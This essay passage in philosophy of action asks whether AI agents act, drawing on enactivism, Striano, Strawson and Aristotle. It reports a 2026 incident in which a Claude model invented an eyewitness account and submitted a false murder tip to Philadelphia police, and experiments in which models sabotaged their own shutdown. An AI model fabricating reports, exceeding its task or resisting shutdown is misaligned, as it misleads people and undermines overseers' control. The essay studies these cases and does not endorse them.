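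The enactivist can reply that the reward is only a number. If an engineer reversed its sign before training, the program would learn to seek what it would otherwise have avoided, and nothing would be wrong with the program, whereas changing a sign can't make sugar bad for a bacterium.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) presents a model that supposedly satisfies all three conditions at once, but the argument for normativity is that the model can generate goals for feedback control, which is also how a thermostat works. The difficult part is explaining how "meaningful" goals would arise inside the system, which the paper acknowledges isn't yet clear.

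*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) concerns an autonomous software agent on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The paper treats normativity only as an economic precondition, a quantity that must stay above zero. We can imagine a stronger version in which the AI agent in the refund case had to pay for its own computing from the fees it earned, and its program and memory were deleted if its account ran out. Failing to recover the 4,800 euros might then end its existence.

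An AI system facing deletion arguably has nothing to lose, because deletion is a rule that people enforce and could suspend, while a cell decays by itself. Many of the threats that people face are also rules, such as dismissal for poor work, but a dismissed clerk stays alive and still gets hungry. To give a machine a similar need, engineers would have to build a system that must rebuild its own working parts as they wear out. Jaeger expects anything of this kind to come from a biological laboratory. Barandiaran and colleagues say only that the organisation they require isn't restricted to living organisms. Their case is therefore strong against present AI agents, but it doesn't rule out machines in general.

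### Goals that came from someone else

People often confuse this argument with a different one, that an AI system's goals are derived. The second argument isn't about life, and a living thing could also have derived goals.

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the philosopher Elena Popa describes a program that monitors its users' mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and when the signs are ambiguous it overestimates the risk of self-harm. This overestimate makes sense only given the designers' goal of getting people to seek help. Popa allows that a system may set goals for itself, but only as sub-goals that serve the ones in its design. The credit note fits her description, since the AI agent found that route itself but took it to serve the manager's goal.

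Popa thinks AI systems have a kind of agency that depends on human goals, and that moral responsibility therefore stays with people. Denying that they are agents at all requires the stronger premise that a being with only derived goals can't act.

The usual reply, which Sebo makes, is that human aims also depend on biology and upbringing. Popa would answer that nature and upbringing aren't designers with a purpose. But farmers breed and train sheepdogs to herd, and we still say that the dog is rounding up the sheep. Someone could answer that the dog has other goals of its own, such as eating, but that changes the objection to the enactivist's, which is that the AI agent has no needs.

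The two arguments lead to different conclusions about artificial life. Popa says that if scientists designed organisms that could reproduce, the research project's goals would explain the reproduction. For an enactivist, a cell made in a laboratory has its own norms as soon as it begins to maintain itself. The enactivist view seems stronger to me, because a poison would be bad for the cell whatever the scientists wanted, even though their purpose explains why it exists.

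Origin also seems to matter less than present function when there is no designer. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact double of himself. He denied that the double would have thoughts, since it had no history of learning what words refer to. But if it dodged a falling branch, few people would say that the dodge merely happened to it.

Barandiaran and colleagues discuss how a goal supplied by someone else can become an agent's own in connection with social norms. A norm may start outside the individual, but she takes it in, acts on it, and succeeds or fails, and the result affects her. The clerk can meet this condition by taking pride in the refund or by worrying about her job. The AI agent can act on the manager's instruction and fail, but it is hard to name an effect of the failure on the agent that would count.

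van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a condition that mentions neither life nor feeling. An agent is a system that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its environment, on the range of things it can do, and on its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They accept that every system's first goals come from a designer, whether a programmer or, metaphorically, "mother nature". What distinguishes agents is that they form new goals while pursuing the old ones. A capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys to crack open food with a stone, and may then set about cracking open all sorts of other objects.

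They concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, because people still prescribed what the models should learn and how. But they thought the characters in the simulated town of Smallville could count as genuine agents inside the simulation, since each character's past shaped its later plans. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier had earlier discussed "self-driving laboratories", in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out. She left open whether this is autonomy or only automation at a higher level.

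By this standard, we can learn little about the AI agent from a single errand. Suppose it remembered past errands and, some weeks after the refund, began checking new supply contracts for credit-note clauses before the company signed them, although nobody had asked it to. It would then have a new goal that grew out of its own history. The manager would praise the clerk for showing the same initiative, but might report it as a fault in the software.

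### Preferences that nobody specified

Training might also give a model goals that no engineer or user chose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether each model's choices fitted a single scale of value. More capable models were more consistent and less likely, for example, to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Developers would probably not have chosen some of the values they found. GPT-4o's choices, for instance, implied that it valued people's lives differently depending on their country.

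*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, casts doubt on results of this kind. They found that minor changes in the format of questions about values could greatly alter models' answers. Purely random answers wouldn't fit a single scale, so Mazeika and colleagues must have measured something other than noise. But a ranking that holds for only one question format may be a product of that format.

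A model's behavior is a useful check on its stated preferences. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared models' stated preferences among topics with their choices as they moved around a virtual environment with varying costs and rewards. The two measures agreed to a notable degree, though more in some models than in others. But the models' answers to a wellbeing questionnaire changed when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning.

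An enactivist would be most interested in signs that a model tries to keep itself going. The research group Palisade reported in 2025 that several models sometimes sabotaged a mechanism about to shut them down during a simple task. One did so in up to 97% of runs, and some did so despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment and argued that its instructions were ambiguous. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared.

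Facal reports that some participants at the Montreal symposium thought apparent resistance to shutdown might indicate emerging agency, while others replied that behaviour alone can't establish real desires. Behaviour could at least show which goal the resistance serves. A researcher could wait until the model had finished its task and then announce the shutdown. A model that had resisted only to finish the task would then have no reason to interfere, while one that valued its own continuation still would.

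All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. They suggest that training can produce consistent tendencies that nobody intended, but that many of these depend on the wording or the task. Even a stable tendency might not be a goal of the model's own. A car can pull to the left without anyone having designed it to, but it doesn't want to go left. An enactivist would still ask whether anything goes badly for the model when it doesn't get what it "prefers".

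### Is life an anthropocentric condition?

A condition that bacteria can meet is much less anthropocentric than Davidson's view, which restricts agency to creatures with language. It may still be biased in favour of living things.

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) points out that the three conditions don't mention life. She argues that some groups meet them, as does a person closely coupled with a device, although neither is alive as a whole. But both meet the conditions through their living parts. Without the person, she says, it seems impossible that anything would have value for the combined system, at least with today's technology. She asks whether this is "biocentric thinking", and she doesn't rule out a future artificial agent that has the functional characteristics of an organism without being biologically alive.

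Tomczyk also discusses an objection by Fred Cummins. The kitten in the table isn't acting when its mother warms it. But if we treat the whole cat family as one system, the warmth comes from inside that system, and the family seems to meet all three conditions. Whether something counts as acting therefore depends on where we draw the boundary, as Abel and colleagues argued for every measurement of agency. This weakens the claim that an agent defines its own boundary without an observer.

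Sterile and dying organisms still act, and critics sometimes raise this as an objection. It applies only to views that require an agent to be able to reproduce or survive for long. A mule can't have offspring, but its cells rebuild themselves like any others, and so do those of a dying woman writing to her children.

The hunger striker is a harder case, because his action works against his own survival. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives or other members of the species, and says that suicide requires great effort to overcome the instinct to survive. That may be true, but it doesn't identify a norm by which the hunger striker succeeds. To find one, an enactivist has to appeal to the striker's identity as a protester, which makes staying alive a precondition of his action rather than the standard for judging it.

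Being alive isn't enough for agency either. The bacterium in the table responds to whether a chemical feeds it, because its swimming depends on its metabolism. Many other bacteria don't make this distinction. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. Such a cell maintains itself, but it responds to the chemical much as a thermostat responds to temperature, and it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test of adapting to changed consequences. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude all single-celled organisms, because their reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what each individual has learned.

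So the AI agent may pass a test that *E. coli* fails but still fail the enactive test, which a more discerning bacterium passes. The enactive test also requires that the consequences matter to the system. The kitten shows that a being can have something at stake without acting. The dispute is over whether anything can act with nothing at stake.

A grammar of action could represent this disagreement with a separate role for whoever gains or loses by the action. In the refund case, the company fills that role for both workers, since the money is the company's. The clerk also fills it, in a small way, but the AI agent doesn't. An enactivist will object that this makes the role of agent too easy to fill, because a system that can't lose anything can fail only by other people's standards. But the letter that the supplier refused failed by the manager's standard, whether the clerk or the AI agent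 had sent it.

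## Is the agent the machine, or a larger system of people and machines?

"The AI agent" in the refund case could mean the model, the harness that runs it, or both together, and some theorists would include the people who assigned the task. The choice matters only when something goes wrong, as it did in July 2026, when an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

### The false tip

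Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several occasions when Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the passage about the false homicide tip. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to work on "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions were never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

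On 18 July, one run reached a page about an unsolved murder, with a form for sending tips to the police. The model's message began "I may have information regarding this case" and mentioned a person "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police in early October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip in the website's records, where it was marked as spam and had gone no further.

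Journalists attributed the false tip differently. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, named the machine. In CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, "Anthropic AI" could refer to either the machine or the company.

### What "Claude" refers to

When the clerk sends a letter, the same person writes it, remembers it later and has to answer for it. In an AI system, these three roles may be separate.

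The model is a set of parameters with fairly stable tendencies, so engineers have to study it to learn whether something similar will happen again. But a model can run in thousands of places at once, and it would be odd to say that the Haiku 4.5 helping a student with an essay that evening had also written to the police.

An instance, or running copy, of a model has its own prompt and history. In an earlier assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that each involved "a single Claude instance" and that Claude had not tried to coordinate with "other agents". By that usage, a second instance would apparently be a second agent. The instance is the natural answer to "which one did it?", since only one instance opened the page.

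It is a loosely connected individual, however. Successive calls may go to different computers, joined only by the text that the harness carries forward. That doesn't disqualify it, because if the clerk fell ill and a colleague finished the refund from her file, the file would join their work in much the same way. A bigger difficulty is that the run had been over for ten weeks when Anthropic found the tip. An engineer could load the old transcript and ask for an explanation, but the answer would come from a new run reading about an earlier one.

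A persona is the character in whose voice a model writes. Developers train Claude models to write as a helpful assistant, but the model wrote the tip as an eyewitness. If the intentions in a model's text belong to whichever character is speaking, the intention to help the police belonged to an eyewitness who didn't exist. The assistant, if it intended anything, intended to complete a sample task. We can't conclude that the tip was only fiction, because an actor who phoned the police in character would still have made a false report.

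The product is the model together with its harness, instructions, tools and filters. Without a tool for submitting forms, the eyewitness's message would have stayed on Anthropic's computers. A product can also keep its name after the company replaces the model inside it, so "it did this last year too" may be true of the product but false of the model.

The last candidate is the company, Anthropic, which chose to use live webpages, wrote the instructions and was in charge of checking the logs. Companies can be agents in their own right, as List and Pettit argued, and unlike the run, Anthropic still existed in October.

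Either answer can be right, depending on what "agent" means, so a grammar of action has to define the role. In the refund case, the clerk is the agent because she carried out the steps. By the same standard, the agent in the case of the tip was the instance together with its harness. Anthropic set the task, so like the finance manager, it had the role Greimas called the sender.

### Striano's theory of action

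Francesco Striano, a moral philosopher at the University of Turin, would object that this looks too narrowly at individuals. His 2024 paper *Can artificial agents act?* proposed a "de-humanised" theory of action meant to cover any artificial entity.

He begins with new materialism, a group of theories in which matter organises and changes itself without a mind to move it. Jane Bennett attributes agency to an "assemblage", a grouping of people and things. Karen Barad speaks of "intra-action", in which things become distinct through their relation to each other, whereas things that interact already exist separately. On this view, agency is something that happens rather than something anyone possesses. The false tip would be an event in an arrangement that included a web form, a model, some instructions and a random choice of page.

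Striano values this approach because it can explain surprising results from AI without crediting the machine with intelligence or consciousness. But he thinks it leaves out the power that one part of a system can have over another. An assembly line, for instance, imposes a rhythm on its workers and affects their posture. He also worries about what he calls techno-fatalism, the idea that the results of technology simply happen and so nobody can steer them.

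Striano therefore wants to describe the parts as well as the whole, and borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Calling a quark a quark makes no difference to the quark, so quarks are an "indifferent kind". The members of an "interactive kind" change in response to how others classify them. Hacking connected this with awareness, but Striano thinks machines can qualify without it. His example is a computer, which can be a tool, an agent or part of a network, depending on how people use and describe it. This isn't very convincing, because it's the people who respond to the description. A language model is a better example, since a prompt that describes it as a cautious lawyer will change what it writes.

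### Feedback and the start of an act

Striano uses cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s, to describe the relations between the parts. Its central idea is feedback, in which the result of a system's behaviour changes what the system does next. Causation runs in one direction when someone switches on a lamp, but it ran in a circle in the refund case, where the AI agent's first letter brought a refusal and the refusal changed the agent's second letter.

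Striano uses feedback to distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine runs a programme that someone else has fixed, while an autonomous one can modify its own behaviour in light of what it has or hasn't achieved. He prefers to call autonomous machines "reflexive", a term he takes from the philosopher Yuk Hui, because "autonomy" suggests a will. Everything a reflexive machine does has a cause, but effects keep feeding back to alter their causes, so it may be impossible to predict where the whole system will end up.

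His account of the act comes from George Herbert Mead, an American philosopher and social psychologist of the early twentieth century. Mead counted the beginning of an act, including the stimulus and the readiness to respond to it, as part of the act. On this account, the clerk's second letter begins before she starts typing, with the supplier's refusal and her readiness to treat a refusal as a problem. Mead also distinguished immediate responses from deferred ones, in which the individual has time to select which stimulus to respond to and how.

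Striano takes the idea of a metastable equilibrium from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology. It is a balance that holds for now but that a small change could upset. For example, when water has cooled below its freezing point but is still liquid, a tap on the glass can freeze it. Striano defines an action as "purposeful behaviour aimed at solving compatibility problems" and at establishing metastable equilibria by passing on information.

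The refund fits this definition well. The company needed its money back, but the supplier wouldn't return cash after closing its books. A letter offering a credit note resolved the conflict, and the two firms' accounts balanced, at least until the next invoice. The description is the same whether the clerk or the AI agent sent the letter.

### What people and machines share on this theory

Striano holds that people and AI systems both receive stimuli, process them, respond and act back on the source. Both also have what he calls an inner purpose, which in an AI system is to solve problems in a finite number of steps and to adjust its strategy according to the results. In his view, they differ mainly in how they select a response. He writes that a human mind uses various mechanisms, whereas a computer follows a strictly binary logic.

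A computer's binary circuits are a poor basis for distinguishing the AI agent from the clerk. A language model running on those circuits assigns probabilities to many thousands of possible fragments of text and usually samples from them. We could equally call people binary because a nerve cell either fires or doesn't. Any important difference between how the clerk and the agent choose has to lie in how each compares a second demand for cash with a request for a credit note.

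The theory also counts too many things as action. Wiener's own examples of feedback include the thermostat, and Mead's scheme, as Striano uses it, includes immediate responses in mechanical systems. So a thermostat acts, although it fails Kenton and colleagues' test of adapting to changed consequences. The tickled sleeper is a worse problem, because a jerk of the arm is an immediate response to a stimulus and the theory gives no clear reason to exclude it. The word "purposeful" doesn't exclude it either, since Striano describes a system's most basic tendency as keeping information circulating, and a reflex does that too.

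He could solve this by reserving "action" for deferred responses. The clerk and the AI agent would still qualify, but the sleeper and the thermostat would not. He would have to give up the aim of including every artificial entity, which would be a small loss. The narrower account is useful to a common grammar because it treats a refusal as part of the action that follows it.

### Agency as a social status

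Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, also reject the idea that agency belongs to an individual, but they argue that it is a status that emerges from how people treat one another in social interaction. The same system may therefore have agency for one observer and lack it for another. They think it makes no sense to say that AI models have "increasing agency", as if someone could measure it inside the model.

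They take their account of this status from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability:

- **Flexibility** covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react.
- **Accountability** covers other people's praise or blame, the right to do something, and the duty to do it.

Timaite and Castelle checked six well-known definitions of software agents from the 1990s against this list. All six included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, also included anticipation and a form of duty. The field had defined agents with almost no reference to accountability.

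They suggest three questions for anyone who uses an AI agent today: would you blame it for a failure, is it truly answerable for what it did, and would you give it a gift and expect one in return? They think the questions sound absurd and that this shows how little agency the systems have. They add that blaming a model is pointless because it can't go on learning from experience. That is less true of an agent with a memory file, though adding "never submit police forms" to the file would be closer to correcting a procedure than to blaming the agent.

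The police response in Philadelphia fits their account. The department described an AI system presenting invented information as a witness's, but nobody asked the system, Haiku 4.5, to account for itself. The department addressed its demand to people who could answer: "Technology companies must take all appropriate steps".

But someone can be an agent without being accountable, even in ordinary cases. A baby who throws a cup on the floor is acting, although nobody expects her to answer for it. Timaite and Castelle mention the complaint that theories modelled on human adults leave out children, and their own theory leaves them out too. Enslaved people are a harder case, because they were acting even while courts refused to hear them as witnesses or as parties to a contract. The courts were wrong, and a theory on which agency is nothing more than recognition can't explain what they were wrong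 about, even though other people around them did recognise the enslaved people's agency.

### Who ought to count as an agent?

In *Artificial Systems*, a 2023 conference abstract, Fabio Tollon argues that agency isn't "out there" in the world for us to discover. When we ask whether something is an agent, we want to know whether it is responsible for what it did. Tollon is therefore less concerned with whom people happen to recognise as an agent than with why we are asking and how such systems ought to fit into our lives. If the police want to prevent another false tip, they have good reason to treat Anthropic as the agent, because only Anthropic can change the instructions or the model.

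In 1949 H. L. A. Hart suggested something similar, that "he did it" doesn't describe an event so much as hold a man responsible for it. Peter Geach objected in 1960 that we can use the same words without holding anyone responsible, for example after "if". If an investigator at Anthropic had said, "If Haiku sent this, the log will show a form submission," she would have been making a claim about what happened, which she could check against the log before anyone considered blame. Hart later gave up the view. Tollon's proposal has the same weakness if he means it to cover action in general, since we also say that people hum or make tea when no question of responsibility arises.

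### Resentment and repair

Responsibility involves feelings as well as rules. In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes we can take toward someone who has hurt us. In the participant stance, we treat them as a party to a relationship and may feel resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. In the objective stance, we treat them as something to manage, cure or train. The philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel has applied the participant stance to AI.

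Strawson also distinguished different kinds of plea. "She didn't know" or "he was pushed" excuses a person without removing them from the relationship. "He's only a small child" suggests that resentment is out of place altogether. Most of Anthropic's response to the tip was objective in Strawson's sense. The company turned off live internet access for its internal tests and said it was modifying its training. But it also wrote, in a sentence that Bot Mutiny quotes, that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and not trying to mislead anyone. This has the form of an excuse, like one a manager might make for a junior employee. It may have been only a diagnosis, though, since engineers also need to know whether a model was trying to deceive.

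We can check whether the participant stance makes sense here by imagining a temporary worker with the same instructions. If she practised on a murder-tip form, people would be angry with her even if she meant no harm, because she should have thought of the victim's family. Strawson describes resentment as a response to ill will or lack of regard. To resent Haiku 4.5, we would have to believe that it could have shown regard for the family and failed to. People can shout at a printer without believing this about it, so getting angry with a machine doesn't show that they see it as a participant.

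### When people blame machines

Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested this kind of judgement in a 2021 experiment. They asked 513 people to read about an agent that knowingly risked causing serious harm. The agent was a human, a group or a robot, and the harm either happened or didn't. People blamed all three to a similar degree and attributed similar mental states to them. They tended not to say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a metaphorical sense, even when given that option.

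Surprisingly, people blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggested that people sense a danger in blaming a robot for real harm, because doing so could excuse the responsible humans. Timaite and Castelle cite the study as evidence that people look for a human to hold accountable when a robot causes harm.

People may also hold machines to different norms. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues reported two online experiments, with a total of 316 participants, about a choice between sacrificing one person and letting several die. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to make the sacrifice, and blamed the robot more if it didn't. In a later study of cars that share control with a driver, Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when the car and driver both made a mistake, people put less of the blame on the car.

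These experiments used imaginary robots and cars, mostly before anyone had used a modern AI agent. Fabian Anicker and Golo Flaßhoff came closer to current systems by having people talk to ChatGPT. In the questionnaire afterwards, some treated it as an agent and others didn't. These findings show when people blame machines, but not whether they are right to. The participants who blamed Stuart and Kneer's robot might have been less willing to do so if the story had described the company that sold it.

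### Who sent the tip?

The next table applies each view to the tip. Striano, Tollon, and Timaite and Castelle all wrote before July 2026, so the answers are inferences from their positions.

| View | Who did it? | Who should answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| New materialism | The whole arrangement of form, model, instructions and test | Unclear, since the view singles out no part |
| Striano | The AI system, as part of a larger system | Everyone who designed, ran or supervised it |
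| Timaite and Castelle | Whoever people treat as accountable, so Anthropic in the police's eyes | Anthropic |
| Tollon | It depends on why we ask; Anthropic, if we want to prevent a repeat | Anthropic |
| Participant stance | Anthropic, unless it makes sense to resent the model | Anthropic |

The views agree much more about who should answer for the act than about who performed it. Someone could accept all the entries for Anthropic in the last column and still say that the instance with its harness sent the tip.

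### Does calling the machine an agent protect its makers?

Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by blaming its AI agent for what happened. They prefer a system of licences, like the one California has used to grant and withdraw permission for self-driving cars. But their theory makes the warning harder to state. If a company persuaded everyone to hold the machine accountable, the machine would have the status they identify with agency. They could call this bad policy, but they couldn't say the public was wrong about who was an agent.

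Striano thinks that recognising artificial agents increases human responsibility. He finds it implausible that designers are always to blame for what a trained system does, since nobody holds his parents and schoolteachers responsible for what he writes. He distinguishes responsibility, a duty that several people can share, from accountability, which is an obligation for outcomes and can fall on only one party. Following the philosopher Trystan Goetze, he holds that a person is accountable for an event only if they had some control over whether it occurred and knew, or should have known, that it could result from what they did.

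Striano argues that people don't meet these conditions when they can't predict and control an autonomous system. In his view, they can't then be accountable for the outcome, but they have a greater duty to plan for failure and leave room for feedback. His example is a Dutch scandal in which the tax authority falsely accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He attributes the accusations to SyRI, but the tax authority used its own risk model. He holds that no individual who built or trained the algorithm was guilty, but that they all shared responsibility with the public bodies that should have supervised it.

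His advice about feedback fits the false tip well. The police website returned nothing that corrected the model, and the test ran for weeks before anyone noticed what the model had sent. But his argument about accountability doesn't work here. Anyone could have predicted that a program with permission to submit forms on random live pages would eventually submit one that mattered, even though nobody could have predicted that it would open a page about that particular murder. Similarly, a dog's owner should shut the gate even if she can't predict whom the dog will bite. Anthropic also had control, because it could have turned off internet access in July as easily as it did in October.

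So Striano concedes too much when he allows that nobody may be accountable for an autonomous system's actions. The fear of agency washing rests on the assumption that there is a fixed amount of agency, so that if the machine did something, its makers didn't. We don't reason that way about employees. If the clerk had sent a false tip while following the company's instructions, she would have sent it, and the police would still have had good reason to contact her employer.

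## Can a machine act for its own sake, or only produce results?

Even if the AI agent in the refund case did send the letters, it may have acted only for the sake of a product, as a builder does. Praxis in Aristotle's strict sense, which differs from Arendt's, must be done for its own sake. Several philosophers have used this definition to argue that machines can make things but never act.

### Making something and acting well

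In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separated making, which aims at a product, from praxis, in which acting well is itself the end. He held that neither is a form of the other. A house with a leaking roof is badly built, however hard the builder worked. By contrast, someone who keeps a promise may produce nothing, but she has still achieved her end, which was to act well.

Aristotle classed practical wisdom, the ability to judge well how to act, as a virtue and not a craft, partly because deliberate mistakes count differently in the two. A potter who spoils a pot on purpose, perhaps to show a pupil what can go wrong, is a better potter than one who can't help spoiling it. But someone who cheats a friend on purpose is worse than someone who does it by accident.

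Müller (2018), in *Practical and Productive Thinking in Aristotle*, finds another difference between productive and practical reasoning. A doctor reasons productively when she concludes that health requires a uniform state of the body, that this requires heat, and so warms the patient. Her own wishes don't appear in this reasoning, and anyone could follow it as a recipe. She could also use the same knowledge to make someone ill, so a desire or decision has to determine how she uses it. Practical reasoning, by contrast, starts from the reasoner's own desire for what she is working out how to achieve, and it can't be separated from her.

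Praxis begins in the right kind of choice. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because an inspector is watching does what a just person would do, but not for its own sake. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, quotes Aristotle's conditions from Book II: the person must know what she is doing, choose the act for itself, and do it from a firm and unchanging character.

She also needs practical wisdom, which is good judgement about what makes for a good life as a whole, applied to the case in front of her. Aristotle remarked that young people can be good mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom takes experience. He thought only a good person could have it, whereas a swindler can have cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one has set.

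A single event can be both making and acting. Suppose a neighbour's house burns down and a builder puts up a new one without charge. The house is a product, but building it is also an act of generosity. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle meant to separate two kinds of activity or two aspects of the same activity. The second reading fits this case better, because the builder is generous by producing something.

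Mariz (2014), in *A finalidade poiética da ação na Ética aristotélica*, also doubts that the division is rigid. She points out that Aristotle denied praxis to animals in his ethics but used the same word in his biology for how they feed and walk, and even for how their organs work. She argues that human praxis has a product of its own, the excellence of the person who acts, because people shape their characters by what they do.

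### The argument that machines only make

Enríquez, Alonso-Stuyck and Martínez-Villaseñor (2023), in *The Language of Nature and Artificial Intelligence in Patient Care*, apply the distinction to hospitals. For them, listening to a patient or consoling her is praxis, while monitoring her vital signs or dispensing her drugs is poiesis, which machines may do better than people. Their argument against machine praxis runs roughly like this:

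1. The end of praxis is the action itself.
2. The operations of an artificial system find their meaning in the results people obtain through them.
3. This is because technology is by nature a means, while a person is by nature an end.
4. So artificial systems can only make things, and people can delegate making to them but not praxis.

Enríquez and colleagues concede that even consoling someone has a productive side, and that advanced AI could therefore emulate it to some extent. A patient might feel better after talking to a machine, but in their view the machine could not have consoled her for the sake of consoling her.

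An action can be its own end and still have results, as the builder's generosity did. So the fact that the AI agent recovered 4,800 euros doesn't show that it was only making something. Suppose the supplier swaps two digits and issues a credit note for 8,400 euros. The clerk points out the mistake, so her company gives up 3,600 euros it had no right to. Recovering the payment was making, but correcting the note was an honest act, and she may have had no reason beyond honesty. If the AI agent sends the same correction, anyone who accepts the argument has to explain why that isn't an honest act too.

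The claim that artificial operations find their meaning in results is also true of most human work. The company bought the software and hired the clerk for the same reason, to get things done. *Praxis and Poesis in Aristotle's Practical Philosophy* goes further, holding that modern society judges every action by its result and can hardly understand doing something for its own sake. It also offers a test, which is that making is better the less time it takes, whereas the time doesn't matter for an activity people value for itself. A refund is better in a day than in a month, but a dinner with friends doesn't improve by being shorter. By this test, the refund errand is making, whether the clerk or the software handles it, and so is nearly everything else in the clerk's working day.

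Enríquez and colleagues could answer that the clerk is capable of praxis even if her job rarely calls for it, but that software is not capable of it at all. Their argument would then depend on the claim that technology is by nature a means. Since that claim is about what a machine is, nothing a machine does could count against it. They also hold that only human beings can do something purely for its own sake. This makes being human part of the definition of praxis, which assumes the conclusion.

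### Natural things and artefacts

At the Montreal symposium in May 2026, Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how professionals use AI, gave a reason for treating AI as a means. According to Facal, she used Aristotle's distinction between *physis* (nature) and *techne* (craft). Natural beings have an internal source of purpose, whereas artefacts get their purposes from someone else, and she placed current AI systems closer to artefacts. She added that human judgement involves more than producing suitable outputs, because people can justify and defend their judgements and have to answer for them.

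Martínez Barrera (2023), in *“Inteligencia artificial”. Ontología y ética*, describes the difference as one of initiative. He says an "automobile" doesn't deserve its name, since somebody has to start it and drive or instruct it, while a bacterium needs only suitable surroundings. He also wrote that ChatGPT would never ask anything, because asking takes initiative. Chatbots now often ask their users questions, so he would have to say that these questions only carry out someone else's design.

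He could support this with Aristotle's example of a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is inside the patient, but only because the patient happens to be a doctor. Similarly, an AI agent may rewrite its own notes without being the source of its own purposes.

But how something came to exist doesn't settle what governs it now. A doctor's skill may restore a patient's health, but the body then maintains itself. On one reading, Aristotle allowed that a natural being could have an artificial cause. Cooper, in *Examining Aristotle's Substance*, suggests that advances in AI autonomy could justify rethinking the line between artefacts and natural substances.

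An internal source of purpose isn't enough for praxis either. On Aristotle's view, an oak has such a source, but it doesn't act well or badly. To exclude the AI agent from praxis, we would need to know why a being without such a source can't act well, and the distinction between nature and craft doesn't explain that.

### Could software have virtues?

Tabaczek, who follows Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, asks whether AI could have the settled character that praxis requires. He first defines virtue thinly, as a stable and reliable disposition that improves how an agent uses one of its powers. He imagines a text-correction program that begins looking for words missing from its dictionary. Under the thin definition, we could call this disposition a virtue, even though an engineer chose the program's goal. Virtues also come from repeated action, which is at least loosely like machine learning.

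For Aquinas, full moral virtue involves the emotions and depends on an intuitive grasp of first principles, such as that we should pursue good and avoid evil. It also belongs to a being that consciously discovers and freely chooses its ultimate end, happiness. Tabaczek concludes that AI can't have this kind of virtue. He describes AI's behaviour as "teleonomic", meaning that a program directs it towards a goal, and adds that someone has imposed AI's program from outside.

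The word "teleonomic" doesn't help Tabaczek much, because biologists introduced it to describe living things. He himself quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who wrote that behaviour based on an organism's genetic code is "no more nor less purposive than the actions of a computer". If Mayr was right, animals and software are alike in this respect. The only remaining difference is that software's program comes from outside it, which is the same point about artefacts made earlier.

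Tabaczek suggests that we could still speak of "machine" virtues, such as machine prudence in a system that chooses treatments for a particular patient, or invent new words. He also discusses Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp, who argued in 2022 that AI systems can behave virtuously without being virtuous. We could then call both corrections of the credit note honest behaviour. But the clerk and the software would have only the word in common if "honest" meant one thing for the clerk's character and another for the software's.

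### Honest whatever the outcome

Facal reports that Patricia Gautrin, another speaker in Montreal, wanted researchers to cultivate good dispositions in AI systems without assuming that the systems have subjective experience. If developers train the AI agent to be honest whatever the outcome, honesty might be an end in itself for the agent, or only another target that someone specified.

Engineers could begin by changing the results of honesty, much as Kenton and colleagues changed where their mouse could find cheese. They could tell the AI agent that the supplier never checks its credit notes, or that the manager rewards the largest recoveries. If the agent still corrects the 8,400 euros, it isn't being honest for the sake of those results.

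A simple rule that compares two figures would also pass this test, so engineers should also vary the case so that honesty requires something different. For example, the supplier might ask whether the credit note matches the amount in its own records, when the agent knows those records contain the same mistake. Answering "yes" would be truthful but would deceive the supplier. An agent that only avoids false statements would still say yes, while one that aims at honesty would add that both figures are wrong.

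An agent that passed both tests would stay honest even when honesty no longer brought any benefit, and would adjust its words to what honesty required. That is a large part of doing something for its own sake, and we can describe it without mentioning human beings.

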